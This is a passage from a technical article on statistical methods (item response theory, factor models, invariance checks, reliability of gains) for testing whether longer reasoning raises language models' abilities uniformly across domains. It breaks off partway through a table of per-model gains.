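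A logit in mathematics is not strictly comparable with a logit in biology, because its size depends on the questions. The common-shift model requires the ratio γ*ₖ*/λ*ₖ* to be equal in all domains, and researchers can check this despite the difference in units. Changing the unit in one domain multiplies γ*ₖ* and λ*ₖ* by the same number, so their ratio stays the same.

### A worked example

Suppose a comparison of many models at a low reasoning budget gives loadings of 1.0 for mathematics, 1.0 for cyber attack and 0.8 for biology recall. A tester then raises the budget of two models, A and B. The table shows three invented sets of results. The forecasts of B's gains in cyber attack and biology use only the loadings, A's gains and B's gain in mathematics.

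| Pattern | Gains of A (maths, cyber, biology) | Gains of B (maths, cyber, biology) | Common-shift forecast | Shared-gain forecast | Separate-gains forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common shift | 0.90, 0.90, 0.72 | 0.45, 0.45, 0.36 | 0.45, 0.36 | 0.45, 0.36 | 0.90, 0.72 |
| Shared gain | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.36 | 0.40, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.10 |
| Separate gains | 0.90, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.16 | 0.18, 0.02 | 0.80, 0.10 |

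In the common-shift row, δ is 0.9 for A and 0.45 for B, and multiplying δ by the loadings λ reproduces every gain. The shared-gain forecast is equally good because A's gains are already proportional to λ.

In the shared-gain row, B still gains exactly half as much as A in every domain, so one factor is enough. But the ratio γ/λ is only 0.14 for biology, compared with 1 for mathematics and 0.89 for cyber attack. We might see this pattern if extra reasoning helps a model work through a problem but not recall a fact it never learned. The common-shift forecast would put B's gain in biology at seven times its actual size.

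In the last row, B gains little in mathematics but almost as much as A in cyber attack. A developer who relied on either one-factor account would expect a cyber attack gain of about 0.2 logits but see 0.7.

Data from two models can illustrate these patterns but not establish them. Two points always lie on a straight line, so the gains in mathematics and cyber attack correlate perfectly even in the separate-gains row, where B is lower on both. If each domain also had a fixed gain that all models received, a single factor would fit any two rows of numbers exactly. The difference between 0.05 and 0.10 in biology is also smaller than the noise in a single run.

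The example also shows why researchers should test the proportions of gains instead of asking how much of a gain is "general". A's gains of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10 could come from a small general shift of 0.125 plus large special gains in mathematics and cyber attack, or equally well from a general shift of 0.9 that something cancelled almost completely in biology.

### How the question looks in studies of people

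Psychologists have faced the same question about schooling. If education raises the general factor, it should improve all mental abilities in proportion to their loadings on that factor. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tested this on 1,091 people in Scotland. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and all took ten varied tests at about 70. The study compared three versions of a statistical model. In the first, years of schooling affected the ten tests only through the general factor. The second added direct effects on two tests. In the third, schooling directly affected seven tests and had no effect on the general factor.

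All three versions fitted the data well, so a researcher who tested only the purely general one would have had no reason to doubt it. The version with no effect on the general factor fitted best. It beat the purely general version by 19 points and the mixed version by 10 on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Analysts usually treat a difference of 10 as strong evidence.

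Ritchie and colleagues' best model is closer in form to the shared-gain model than to the separate-gains model, although they describe the result as improvement in specific skills. It multiplies each person's years of schooling by a coefficient that differs between tests. The coefficients ran from zero, for three tests of holding items briefly in memory, to 0.15, for remembering a story. Schooling was not assigned at random, so other differences between the people could have produced part of the pattern. This problem is easier to avoid with a reasoning budget, because the tester sets the budget.

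The implications of such a result depend on what the general factor is. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* contrasts two views. If the factor is a cause that acts on many abilities, the evidence suggests that schooling does not change it. If the factor reflects narrower abilities that influence one another, schooling could act only on those abilities, so we would expect no direct effect on the factor. Similarly, rejecting the common-shift model would show that longer reasoning changes abilities in proportions that do not match the differences between models, but not that language models lack a general ability.

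Research on ageing shows that changes in ability can have a general factor. In *Structure and Correlates of Cognitive Aging in a Narrow Age Cohort*, Tucker-Drob, Briley and colleagues (2014) tested members of a Scottish cohort at about 70 and again at about 73, measuring spatial ability, speed, memory and accumulated knowledge. They estimated one general factor for the levels at 70 and another for the changes over the three years. On average, the first explained 64 per cent of the variance in levels and the second explained 48 per cent of the variance in changes. Both factors explained the least variance in knowledge, at 50 and 30 per cent. A common shift would produce roughly this pattern, but a similar order of loadings is much weaker evidence for one than proportional loadings would be. The 48 per cent average also suggests that the truth may lie between the accounts, with a shared factor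 explaining about half of the variation in changes and separate changes explaining the rest.

### Calibrating the questions

The analysis of a crossed experiment starts with calibration, in which researchers use many models' answers to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. Questions that almost every model fails or almost every model solves contribute little. In *Measuring change for a multidimensional test*, Cho, Athay and Preacher (2013) started with 20 usable questions for a study of schoolchildren's progress in mathematics and dropped six because hardly any child solved them in the early rounds. Dropping hard questions is a drawback in a study of gains, because models might solve some of them with a larger reasoning budget.

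Like GIM, *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) treats one model under different conditions as several test-takers. This gives the calibration more data, but it assumes measurement invariance, meaning that a question is equally difficult and discriminating in every condition.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the standard definition, which comes from the psychometrician William Meredith. Applied to budgets, it requires that

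P(answer | θ, budget) = P(answer | θ)

If two test-takers have the same ability θ, they should have the same chance of answering each question correctly, even if one is a strong model at a low budget and the other is a weaker model at a high budget. Metric invariance is a weaker condition that requires only equal loadings and lets difficulties change across budgets. It is enough for comparing how tests relate to one another, but not for measuring a gain, because a change in difficulty can look like a change in ability.

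Suppose that on half the questions in a biology test, a larger budget lets the model work out the answer, and success rises by 1 logit. The other half require facts that the model either knows or does not, so a larger budget changes nothing. The average gain is 0.5 logits, but no single ability in biology has risen by 0.5. With 80 per cent reasoning questions the average gain would be 0.8, and with 20 per cent it would be 0.2. An estimate of γ for biology would therefore depend mostly on the test's mix of questions.

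An invariance check can only find questions whose difficulty shifts relative to the others. If every question became easier by 0.5 logits, the data would look exactly as if ability had risen by 0.5 logits. Researchers therefore need anchors, which are questions whose difficulty they have reason to think is stable.

Evidence from translated tests suggests that the difficulty of questions can shift a lot when conditions change. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* compares the difficulty of the same questions in different languages. Under the two-parameter model, the average rank correlation of difficulties between languages was only 0.48 for a test of school arithmetic and 0.47 for MMLU. Some of the disagreement must come from estimation error, and translation changes a question's text while a larger reasoning budget does not. Still, the result is a reason to check difficulties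 instead of assuming that they stay the same. Questionnaires for people can have a similar problem. According to *Testing Longitudinal Measurement Invariance of the Dutch PSS-10, MBI-ES, and PANAS*, a 2016 study found that several widely used depression scales did not measure the same thing when patients took them again.

### Checking for questions that shift

The usual check is for differential item functioning, where test-takers of equal ability have different chances of success on a question depending on their group. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to models from different developers on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests. It sorted the models into three bands of estimated ability and compared developers only within each band. For reasoning budgets, the groups would be low and high budget.

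When the researchers matched models on their overall score, several questions appeared to work differently for different developers' models. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched on the score for the same kind of request. If a larger budget improves mathematics much more than biology, a check that matches models on overall ability will flag mathematics questions as having become easier. Deleting those questions would remove the evidence against a common shift, so a study of gains has to match models on ability within each domain.

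Different checks can also disagree. When Cho and colleagues compared three rounds of testing, one procedure flagged three of their 14 questions and three other procedures flagged none. Tucker-Drob and colleagues worked with whole tests and added assumptions in steps. They first required the same tests to measure the same abilities at both ages, then added equal loadings, equal intercepts (the expected score at a given ability), and finally equal error variances. The loosest version fit best by one index and the strictest by another. They chose the strictest because the loadings and intercepts had hardly changed between the two ages. For budgets, it is reasonable to run the analysis with and without the doubtful questions and see whether γ changes.

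### Tools for estimating abilities and gains

With calibrated questions, researchers can estimate each model's ability in each domain at each budget. They can use multidimensional IRT, the kind of model behind the four-dimensional extension of Epoch's index, with one ability for each domain. To test gains, they must assign questions to domains in advance (a confirmatory analysis) rather than let the program infer which abilities each question depends on (an exploratory analysis). Otherwise, "the gain in cyber attack" might not refer to the same ability at every budget. A question can still belong to two domains, as when an attack on a network requires programming.

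A bifactor model is a special case in which every question depends on the general factor and on exactly one domain factor, and the factors do not correlate:

P(correct) = σ(a*ⱼ* g*ᵢ* + c*ⱼ* d*ᵢₖ* − b*ⱼ*)

The coefficients a*ⱼ* and c*ⱼ* are the question's loadings on the general factor and on its domain factor. The model is useful here because it estimates the general loadings, which give λ, while allowing for domain differences. It needs enough tests for each domain factor. Ritchie and colleagues abandoned a bifactor version because two of its four narrower factors had only two tests each, so those factors added nothing beyond the leftover correlation between the two tests.

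Neither tool describes change by itself. Embretson (1991), in *A Multidimensional Latent Trait Model for Measuring Learning and Change*, proposed treating each change as a new ability that is added to the starting one. At the lowest budget, success depends on initial ability. At the next budget it depends on initial ability plus one gain, and at the budget after that on initial ability plus two gains:

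- lowest budget: logit P = θ*ᵢ* − b*ⱼ*
- next budget: logit P = θ*ᵢ* + δ*ᵢ*₂ − b*ⱼ*
- budget after that: logit P = θ*ᵢ* + δ*ᵢ*₂ + δ*ᵢ*₃ − b*ⱼ*

The statistical model assumes measurement invariance, meaning that a question's difficulty stays the same however long the AI reasons. It also estimates gains directly instead of subtracting one noisy score from another, which lets it separate real differences in gain from chance.

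Cho and colleagues modelled a separate series of gains for each domain. Their 109 seventh-grade pupils took the same mathematics test three times, before and after lessons based on building a skateboard ramp. A model with separate gains for calculation, measurement and reading plans fitted much better than one with a single overall gain, with an AIC of 4,661 against 4,859 (lower is better). In a bifactor version, with one general gain plus a special gain in each skill, the general gain after the lessons had a variance of 1.02 between pupils. The special gain in measurement varied about as much, at 1.07, and the special gains in the other two skills hardly varied.

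The bifactor version had an AIC of 4,700, slightly worse than the version with fully separate gains, but the two tied on a second index, which penalises parameters more heavily. In the version with separate gains, the estimated correlation between the first and third rounds for calculation was exactly −1, which Cho and colleagues suspect was an estimation error. With 109 pupils and 14 questions, they could show that one overall gain was not enough, but not what should replace it.

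These models still cannot tell a common shift from a shared gain, because a general gain counts equally in every question. A test of the three accounts has to add loadings:

gain*ᵢₖ* = γ*ₖ* δ*ᵢ* + ε*ᵢₖ*

Here ε*ᵢₖ* is the part of the gain specific to one model in one domain. Removing ε gives the common-shift model if γ is set equal to λ, and the shared-gain model if γ is estimated freely. Removing the shared term and keeping ε leaves separate gains.

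When there are more than two budgets, researchers can first summarise each test by a slope. *Cognitive Change Before Old Age (11 to 70) Predicts Cognitive Change* describes an analysis that estimates a yearly rate of change for each of ten tests between ages 70 and 82, then fits general and domain factors to the ten rates. For language models, the slope would be the gain per doubling of the budget, which is another reason to space budgets by a constant multiple. A single slope is a good summary only if each doubling adds about the same amount, so it would be misleading where gains level off.

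All these methods need many models. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyses 29 models on 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam and finds one dominant factor. A simulation showed that the data could probably have revealed separate domain factors if they correlated at 0.8 or less, but not if they correlated more strongly. Gains are smaller and noisier than differences between models, so 29 models would reveal even less about them. Researchers can run the same kind of simulation before paying for the experiment.

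One remedy for a small sample is to pull the model's estimates toward a single general factor, as *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) does to stabilise a relative of the bifactor model. This makes sense for measuring overall ability cheaply, but it would bias a test of whether gains are general toward the answer that they are.

### Comparing the accounts on held-out models

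The more flexible accounts will always fit the data at least as closely as the simpler ones. With 20 language models and four domains, there are 80 gains. Once λ is known, the common-shift model describes them with 20 numbers, one for each language model. The shared-gain model uses 23, because it takes three more to set the relative sizes of the four loadings. The separate-gains model uses 80, one for each gain, so it would reproduce all of them perfectly, including the noise.

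Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) show in *AI Cartography* that a close fit can mislead. They compared six factor structures on more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. The structure with a general factor and correlated benchmark factors fitted the correlations most closely. But on held-out answers, it gave a correct answer a higher predicted chance of being right than an incorrect one only 77 per cent of the time. The figure was 95 per cent for the bifactor structure, which does not let the benchmark factors correlate, and 90 per cent for a single general factor.

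In the same comparison, a structure with no general factor also reached 95 per cent, although it fitted the correlations worst. A model's other answers on a benchmark are usually enough to predict a missing one, without any link between benchmarks. A study of gains should therefore hold out all of a model's high-budget results in the domain being predicted.

The test repeats the worked example on a larger scale. Researchers leave out one language model and estimate λ, γ and the average gain in each domain from the remaining models. They then look up the omitted model's gain in mathematics, forecast its gains in the other domains under each account, and measure the errors. They repeat this for every model. Closely related models have to be left out together because, as Hardy and colleagues note, many leaderboard entries are modified copies of a few base models. If a near-copy stayed in the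 sample, every account would look more accurate than it is.

Hardy and colleagues also check whether their model is flexible enough to fit any grouping, by assigning questions to benchmarks at random and fitting everything again. If the random groups work as well as the real ones, the real grouping has no meaning. The same check on gains would replace mathematics, cyber attack and biology with random groups.

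Guedes de Souza and Panisson ran something close to a held-out domain test. They trained a program on two mathematics tests to predict which model would answer a question correctly at a given token limit, then used it to choose models for the science questions in GPQA. Within a single test, information about the token limit improved the choice by 1.6 to 5.7 points. When the program moved from mathematics to science, the same information lowered the share of correct answers from 24.2 to 22.9 per cent. This is a small sign that the effect of a token limit does not carry over between domains. But the study had only four models, and science answers may have needed more tokens to finish before the limit cut them off.

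A mixture of a shared factor and sizeable separate gains may well predict the held-out results best. In that case, the share of variation that the shared factor explains is more informative than which account wins. If the shared factor explained 48 per cent of the variation in cyber-attack gains, as the general factor of change did on average in the Scottish study of ageing, knowing a model's exact score on it would reduce the typical forecast error by only about 28 per cent.

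## How the test can give a false answer

Even in a crossed experiment, errors can make unrelated gains look like one shared gain, or make a shared gain look like several separate ones.

### Percentages, ceilings and guesses

Measuring gains in percentage points can give a false ranking of which domains improved most, and measuring them in logits avoids this. Suppose a model improves from 50 to 70 per cent on a mathematics test and from 90 to 96 per cent on a biology test. In percentage points, the gain in mathematics is more than three times as large. In logits, it is smaller than the gain in biology, because ln(0.70/0.30) − ln(0.50/0.50) is 0.85 and ln(0.96/0.04) − ln(0.90/0.10) is 0.98.

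Taking the logit of a whole test's score is only a partial remedy, because a test mixes easy and hard questions. If a model's log-odds of success are −2 on half the questions and +2 on the other half, it scores 50 per cent. Raising its ability by 1 logit lifts the score to 61 per cent, which looks like a gain of only 0.45 logits. If all the log-odds started at 0, the score would rise to 73 per cent, which corresponds to the full 1 logit. A wide spread of difficulty therefore makes gains look too small. It also shrinks the differences between models in much the same way, so most of the error cancels in the ratio γ/λ. Estimating ability from the individual answers with IRT avoids the problem.

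Three other distortions remain after the change to logits. The figures in this table are invented:

| Distortion | Real change in success | Observed change in score | Real gain (logits) | Apparent gain (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer key in ten is wrong | 80% to 95% | 72% to 85.5% | 1.56 | 0.83 |
| Guessing succeeds one time in four | 10% to 30% | 32.5% to 47.5% | 1.35 | 0.63 |
| The limit cuts off 30% of answers at the low budget and 3% at the high one | 60% to 60% | 42% to 58.2% | 0 | 0.65 |

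Wrong answer keys limit the highest score a model can get, which hides gains mostly in strong models and on nearly solved tests. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to look for wrong keys in seven benchmarks. Their four-parameter IRT model gives each question a guessing floor and also a ceiling, which is the chance that even an arbitrarily strong model matches the official answer. They fitted each question twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0. A ceiling of 0 fits better when stronger models agree less with the official answer, which suggests that the answer is wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, excluding those with no single best answer, a panel of strong models judged 95 per cent to have a wrong key.

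Land and Bikel note that a low ceiling can also mean that a question is too hard for every model tested. A study of gains should therefore look for wrong answer keys at the largest reasoning budget. If every model fails a question at a low budget, some may still solve it with longer reasoning, and deleting it would remove a real gain.

Guessing hides gains mostly in weak models on multiple-choice tests. If the biology test is multiple-choice and the mathematics test asks for a number, biology will seem to respond less to a larger budget even when the real gains are equal. Kearns's logit, which corrects for lucky guesses, recovers the real gain in the table exactly, but it magnifies noise when scores are near the guessing floor. With 100 questions, a score of 32.5 per cent has a standard error of 4.7 points. The corrected logit is −3.2 one standard error below that score and −1.6 one standard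 error above it. The floor may also differ between questions, as in Humanity's Last Exam, where multiple-choice questions have between 2 and 21 options.

Cut-off answers have the opposite effect and create gains where ability has not changed. They affect every test that needs long reasoning, so gains in mathematics, coding and science can rise together only because the model now finishes its answers. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng et al., 2026) avoids most of this problem. When the reasoning reaches its limit, the model is asked for a final answer in a separate message, which does not count towards the budget. A model that has nearly solved the problem can then still give its answer.

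Missing answers can also distort the result, depending on how they are scored. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, 8.2 per cent of the replies contained no readable answer, and for several models these were concentrated in particular subjects. The researchers warn that counting missing answers as errors could create domain factors that do not exist. They kept only models with usable answers to at least 95 per cent of the questions. A study of gains should report the share of missing answers for every model, domain and budget, because a fall in that share can look like a gain in ability.

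### Why gains are noisier than scores

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between test-takers rather than chance. Even when two scores each have a reliability of 0.95, which is very good, the difference between them can still be unreliable, because subtraction removes most of what the scores have in common but none of their error.

Suppose that scores at a low and a high budget each have a variance of 1 across models, a reliability of 0.95 and independent errors, and that they correlate at 0.90. Then:

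- variance of the gains: 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.90 = 0.20
- part due to error: 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10
- reliability of the gains: (0.20 − 0.10)/0.20 = 0.50

If two scores have equal variance, average reliability *r* and correlation *c*, the reliability of the gain between them is (*r* − *c*)/(1 − *c*). For a given *r*, the gains become less reliable as the correlation between the two sets of scores rises. With *r* at 0.95, raising the correlation from 0.90 to 0.94 lowers the reliability of the gains from 0.50 to 0.17.

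Low reliability makes gains in different domains look more separate than they are. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that the correlation between a measure and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability. For gains with a reliability of 0.50, the limit is 0.71, even if the other quantity contains no error. If gains in mathematics and cyber attack both have a reliability of 0.50, their expected correlation cannot exceed the product of the two square roots, which is 0.50, even if one factor completely determines both gains.

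Analysts can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by its limit, but the correction adds no information. Suppose that 20 models show a correlation of 0.25 between the two gains and that the limit is 0.50. The corrected correlation is then 0.50. The 95 per cent interval around the observed correlation runs from about −0.22 to 0.62, so the corrected interval runs from about −0.43 to beyond 1, a range that includes both no relation and a perfect one.

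Repeated runs help much more. If all the error in the example came from variation between runs, averaging five runs at each budget would raise the reliability of the gains from 0.50 to 0.83. Run-to-run variation is often large. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) compared four reasoning models on a question-answering test with 30 runs each, and the scores overlapped so much that a single run of each could reverse their ranking. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that a study with only one run of each combination can't separate this noise from real effects. It puts the smallest detectable difference between two scores at about 1.96 × √2 times the standard error of one score. If that error is 3 points, differences below about 8 points could be chance.

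More questions also help, but they don't reduce errors that come from the grader. *Ask Which, Not How Good* studies benchmarks graded by language models, where a grader may favour one model's style. Adding graders reduces that bias. A bias that is equal at both reasoning budgets cancels out when researchers calculate a gain. But if the grader favours the fuller answers that a model writes after long reasoning, the bias will appear as a gain in every domain that grader scores, which would look like a shared factor.

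### Gains that share a score

With three budgets, researchers might ask whether models that gain a lot from low to medium also gain a lot from medium to high. Both gains use the medium score:

first gain = medium − low

second gain = high − medium

If luck raises the medium score by 3 points, the gain from low to medium rises by 3 and the gain from medium to high falls by 3. When all three scores have equal and independent errors, the errors in the two gains correlate at −0.5. If the gains also have equal variance and a reliability of 0.50, real gains that are unrelated would appear to correlate at −0.25, and real gains that correlate at 0.5 would appear unrelated. A researcher could easily see the negative correlation and wrongly conclude that models which benefit early have little left to gain later.

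The same arithmetic links a gain to its starting score. A model that was unlucky at the low budget has too low a starting score, so its gain looks too large. This makes weak models seem to benefit more from longer reasoning than they do. Researchers can avoid both errors by using different runs for each purpose. With six runs at the medium budget, they can use three to calculate the first gain and the other three to calculate the second. Embretson's model, which estimates all the gains together, also accounts for the shared score.

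Errors can also push gains in different domains in the same direction. If a tester uses the wrong settings for one model's whole low-budget run, that model will appear to gain in mathematics, biology and cyber attack. Running the domains on different days, and checking the settings each time, makes a shared error less likely.

### Too few models

Small samples produce patterns by chance. For example, a correlation between safety measures for AI agents disappeared when researchers had a larger sample. Factor methods are especially vulnerable because they extract the strongest pattern from any data, even if it arose by chance. If 20 models' gains on each of twelve tests were unrelated to their gains on the others, the leading component would still capture about a fifth of the variance on average, although each test contributes only 8 per cent.

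Parallel analysis, which Haznitrama and colleagues used to count factors, protects against this by comparing the data with random numbers. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers and, under a common rule, keeps the first component only if it is larger than the first component in 95 per cent of those tables. The second component is compared with the second random components in the same way, and so on.

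Parallel analysis doesn't show whether the data contain one factor or several closely related ones. To check this, researchers can simulate data in which a single factor explains everything except random variation, using the same numbers of models and questions as the real study. They can then see how much domain structure appears by chance.

*Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* compares 29 models, each at one setting, so it measures differences between models and not gains from longer reasoning. It estimates each model's ability in four subjects and overall. The correlation with overall ability was 0.81 for mathematics, 0.86 for the humanities and social science, and 0.87 for both computer science and biology. A reader could take these figures as proof of a single ability, or could argue that 0.81 leaves room for a separate mathematical one.

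The simulation gives a better basis for judging them. The researchers created hundreds of artificial data sets of the same size as the real one, using the difficulties and discriminations estimated from the real data. When all the questions depended on one ability, the smallest of the four correlations averaged 0.82, so the real value of 0.81 is what one factor would produce. They also simulated two or three separate abilities to see how often each of four statistics would detect them:

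| Statistic | Real value | Average with one simulated ability | Detection rate if the abilities correlate at 0.8 (two abilities / three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the main variation explained by subject labels | 3.5% | 3.1% | 79% / 79% |
| Extra similarity between questions on one subject (in standard deviations) | 0.016 | 0.006 | 55% / 72% |
| Median rank correlation between scores in two subjects | 0.43 | 0.68 | 26% / 31% |
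| Smallest correlation between subject ability and overall ability | 0.81 | 0.82 | 21% / 17% |

The correlations of 0.81 to 0.87 are weak evidence for a single ability, because they would usually be much the same if there were two or three abilities. The study's main evidence for one dominant factor comes from the subject labels, which have the highest detection rate.

The rank correlation of 0.43 is evidence against a single ability. Only 0.6 per cent of the single-ability simulations gave a value that low, which is still unusual after allowing for the four statistics the researchers tried. The simulation could have made subjects agree too closely, because with so few models, between 14 and 26 per cent of the estimated discriminations exceeded the cap of 5 and may have been exaggerated. But the simulated tests were about as reliable as the real one (0.95 against 0.96), so this is unlikely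 to explain the whole gap. Most plausibly, one ability dominates, but models also have modest strengths and weaknesses in particular subjects.

Researchers could test the analysis on simulated data in which the common-shift model is true. They would give each simulated model a single shift, multiply it by the known loadings, add the noise measured in repeated runs, and carry out the full analysis. If the analysis often chose separate gains for these data, the same result in the real data would be weak evidence for separate gains.

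A sample of models can also be smaller than it looks, because variants of one model share most of their training and so tend to gain in the same domains. If 20 models came from five families of four, and gains within a family correlated at 0.8, they would provide about as much information about the average gain as 20/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or six, independent models. Treating them as 20 independent models makes the results look too certain and favours whichever account fits the largest family. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by leaving out near-duplicates, so that no two of their 114 models had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more. An analysis can also reasonably keep the variants if it includes an effect for each family or resamples whole families to calculate the uncertainty.

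### When the model chooses how long to think

Fan and colleagues measured how models divide their reasoning among questions when they control it. They gave seven models mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with one token budget for the whole exam. Models used more tokens on harder questions, with a correlation between difficulty and tokens of 0.33 in the shortest exams and 0.11 in the longest. In the longest exams, they also used much of the budget on the early questions, so the correlation between position and tokens was −0.48. The length of an answer therefore depends on the question's difficulty and position as well as on the budget.

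Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 90 per cent right, and writes 8,000 on hard ones and gets 30 per cent right. Comparing its short and long answers will make long reasoning look harmful, even if the model would have done worse on the hard questions with less reasoning. Comparisons between different models overstate the benefit of long reasoning, because stronger models tend to reason for longer.

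*Latency-Response Theory Model* describes a statistical model of that second pattern. It adapts a method for analysing how long people take over test questions, with two equations for each model *i* and question *j*:

P(correct) = Φ(a*ⱼ* θ*ᵢ* + b*ⱼ*)

ln(length) = ω*ⱼ* − φ*ⱼ* τ*ᵢ* + noise

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which works much like the logistic function, and a higher b means an easier question. Length is the number of reasoning tokens. ω is the usual length for the question, τ is the model's speed, and φ measures how strongly speed affects length on that question. ρ is the correlation between ability and speed across models.

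The researchers fitted these equations to four sets of competition mathematics problems, with a limit of 10,240 tokens for every model. The correlation ρ was strongly negative on all four sets, and stronger on the harder ones, which means that more capable models tended to reason for longer. Using length as well as correctness reduced the average error in predicting unseen answers from 0.269 to 0.183. The 138 test-takers came from just over 80 models, many of which appeared twice with different prompts. The analysis treats all 138 as independent, though the researchers suggest a version that would account for model families.

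This method is useful for ranking models at one budget, but it could produce false gains. It was fitted to data in which more capable models wrote more, so it counts length as evidence of ability. On one set of 30 problems, it ranked a Qwen3 model with 14 correct answers above another with 15, partly because the first had reasoned for longer. If ρ is −0.8 and a larger budget slows a model by one unit of τ, the method's starting estimate of the model's ability rises by 0.8 units, before it uses any of the model's answers. The answers on a long test would largely outweigh this starting estimate, but those on a short test might not, and the false gain would appear in every domain where the model wrote more. A study of gains should therefore estimate ability from correct answers alone.

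### The dispute over human score gains

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether gains in intelligence scores are gains in the general factor, *g*. People usually score higher when they retake a test, and average scores rose across generations during the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. *Score gains on g-loaded tests: No g* (2007), by Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues, concludes that retest gains are not gains in *g*. *Is the Flynn effect on g?* (2013), by te Nijenhuis and van der Flier, combined eleven sets of results covering 16,663 people and estimated a correlation of −0.38 between a test's loading on *g* and the size of the Flynn effect gain. Scores therefore tended to rise least on the tests that best measured *g*.

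That estimate comes from the method of correlated vectors, which Arthur Jensen developed to study differences between ethnic groups. The analyst makes one list of each test's loading on *g* and another of the standardised difference between the two groups or generations on each test, then correlates the two lists. Supporters of the method take a high positive correlation as a sign that the difference is in *g*. The method would be easy to apply to language models, with each benchmark's loading in one list and its gain from a larger budget in the other.

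The common-shift model predicts that gains are proportional to loadings, but a correlation does not test this. If three benchmarks have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and gains of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the correlation is 1, but the ratio of gain to loading falls from 0.67 to 0.29, so the common-shift model is wrong. The method can also miss a real common shift. If loadings ranged only from 0.77 to 0.94, as in the results of Haznitrama and colleagues, and *g* rose by half a unit, the gains would range only from 0.39 to 0.47, a difference that ordinary noise could easily hide. The sample size is also the number of benchmarks, so with twelve benchmarks only a correlation above about 0.58 would be statistically significant.

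*Psychometric problems with the method of correlated vectors applied to item scores* (Wicherts, 2017) reviews evidence of both kinds of error in whole-test data and finds worse problems when researchers apply the method to single questions. In that case, they usually measure a question's loading by its correlation with the total score. This correlation depends on who takes the test, because a question separates test-takers best when about half of them answer it correctly. In one of Wicherts's examples, five questions work in exactly the same way for a low-scoring and a high-scoring group, but the two groups' loadings correlate at −0.72. Raising a model's budget could change the apparent loadings in the same way, even if it changed only the model's ability.

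Wicherts kept one group's answers to 60 questions from Raven's matrices and replaced the other group's with answers to 60 questions about either anxiety and anger or personality. The method still indicated that the groups differed in *g*, even though they had taken different tests.

Te Nijenhuis and a colleague replied that this criticism ignored the statistical corrections they make when combining studies, such as those for sampling error and unreliable loadings. Wicherts (2018) answered in *THIS (METHOD) IS (NOT) FINE* that the problem remains even in perfect data, which need no correction, because the relation between loadings and differences on right-or-wrong questions is not linear. That answer does not apply to the meta-analysis of the Flynn effect, which used whole subtests. Its correlation of −0.38 is still evidence against a pure rise in *g*, but the method's known errors with subtests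 make it weak evidence about what rose instead.

Tests of measurement invariance are more direct. If a factor model with equal loadings and intercepts fits both groups, changes in the factors account for the changes in test scores. If it doesn't fit, the analyst can see which tests changed by more or less than the factors predict. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) checked for invariance in scores from five intelligence tests, including Dutch adults' scores from 1967 and 1999, in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* They found that invariance failed because scores on some subtests had changed by more or less than the underlying abilities could explain, so they could not attribute the gains to those abilities alone.

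For reasoning budgets, the analyst would hold the loadings and intercepts at their low-budget values and allow only *g* to rise. The analysis must also account for testing the same models at both budgets, whereas a comparison of two generations tests different people. It must cover several domains because, as Wicherts notes, verbal tests can be perfectly invariant with one another when the change is in verbal ability and not in *g*. If a single cyber-attack test then rises by more than *g* predicts, the cause may be a peculiarity of that test, such as answers that no longer run out of tokens. A real gain in that domain is more likely if three different cyber-attack tests all rise by more than *g* predicts.

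## What longer reasoning adds in different capability domains

Two studies from 2026 gave the same models larger reasoning budgets across several kinds of work. In GIM, Patel and colleagues raised the thinking level and measured the gains in logits. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, let models use many more tokens than testers usually allow. Neither study fitted a factor model to the gains, but both show how the average gain differs between kinds of work, which is enough to check the main prediction of the common-shift model.

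### Gains by model and category in GIM

GIM's problems need little specialist knowledge but are hard because they combine several demands. In one, a historian quotes a letter dated 1955 and asks where the meeting it mentions took place. A good answer points out that the letter is probably a forgery, because its letterhead contains a ZIP code and the United States introduced ZIP codes only in 1963. In another, the model must follow a character through a picture of a maze without confusing left and right as the character turns.

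Eleven models took the test at three or four thinking levels each, which makes 35 combinations. Ten of them have results at low, medium and high, and their gains in logits were:

| Model | Low to medium | Medium to high | Low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 FL | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| GPT 5.4 Mini | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.74 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
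| GPT 5 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| GPT 5.4 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

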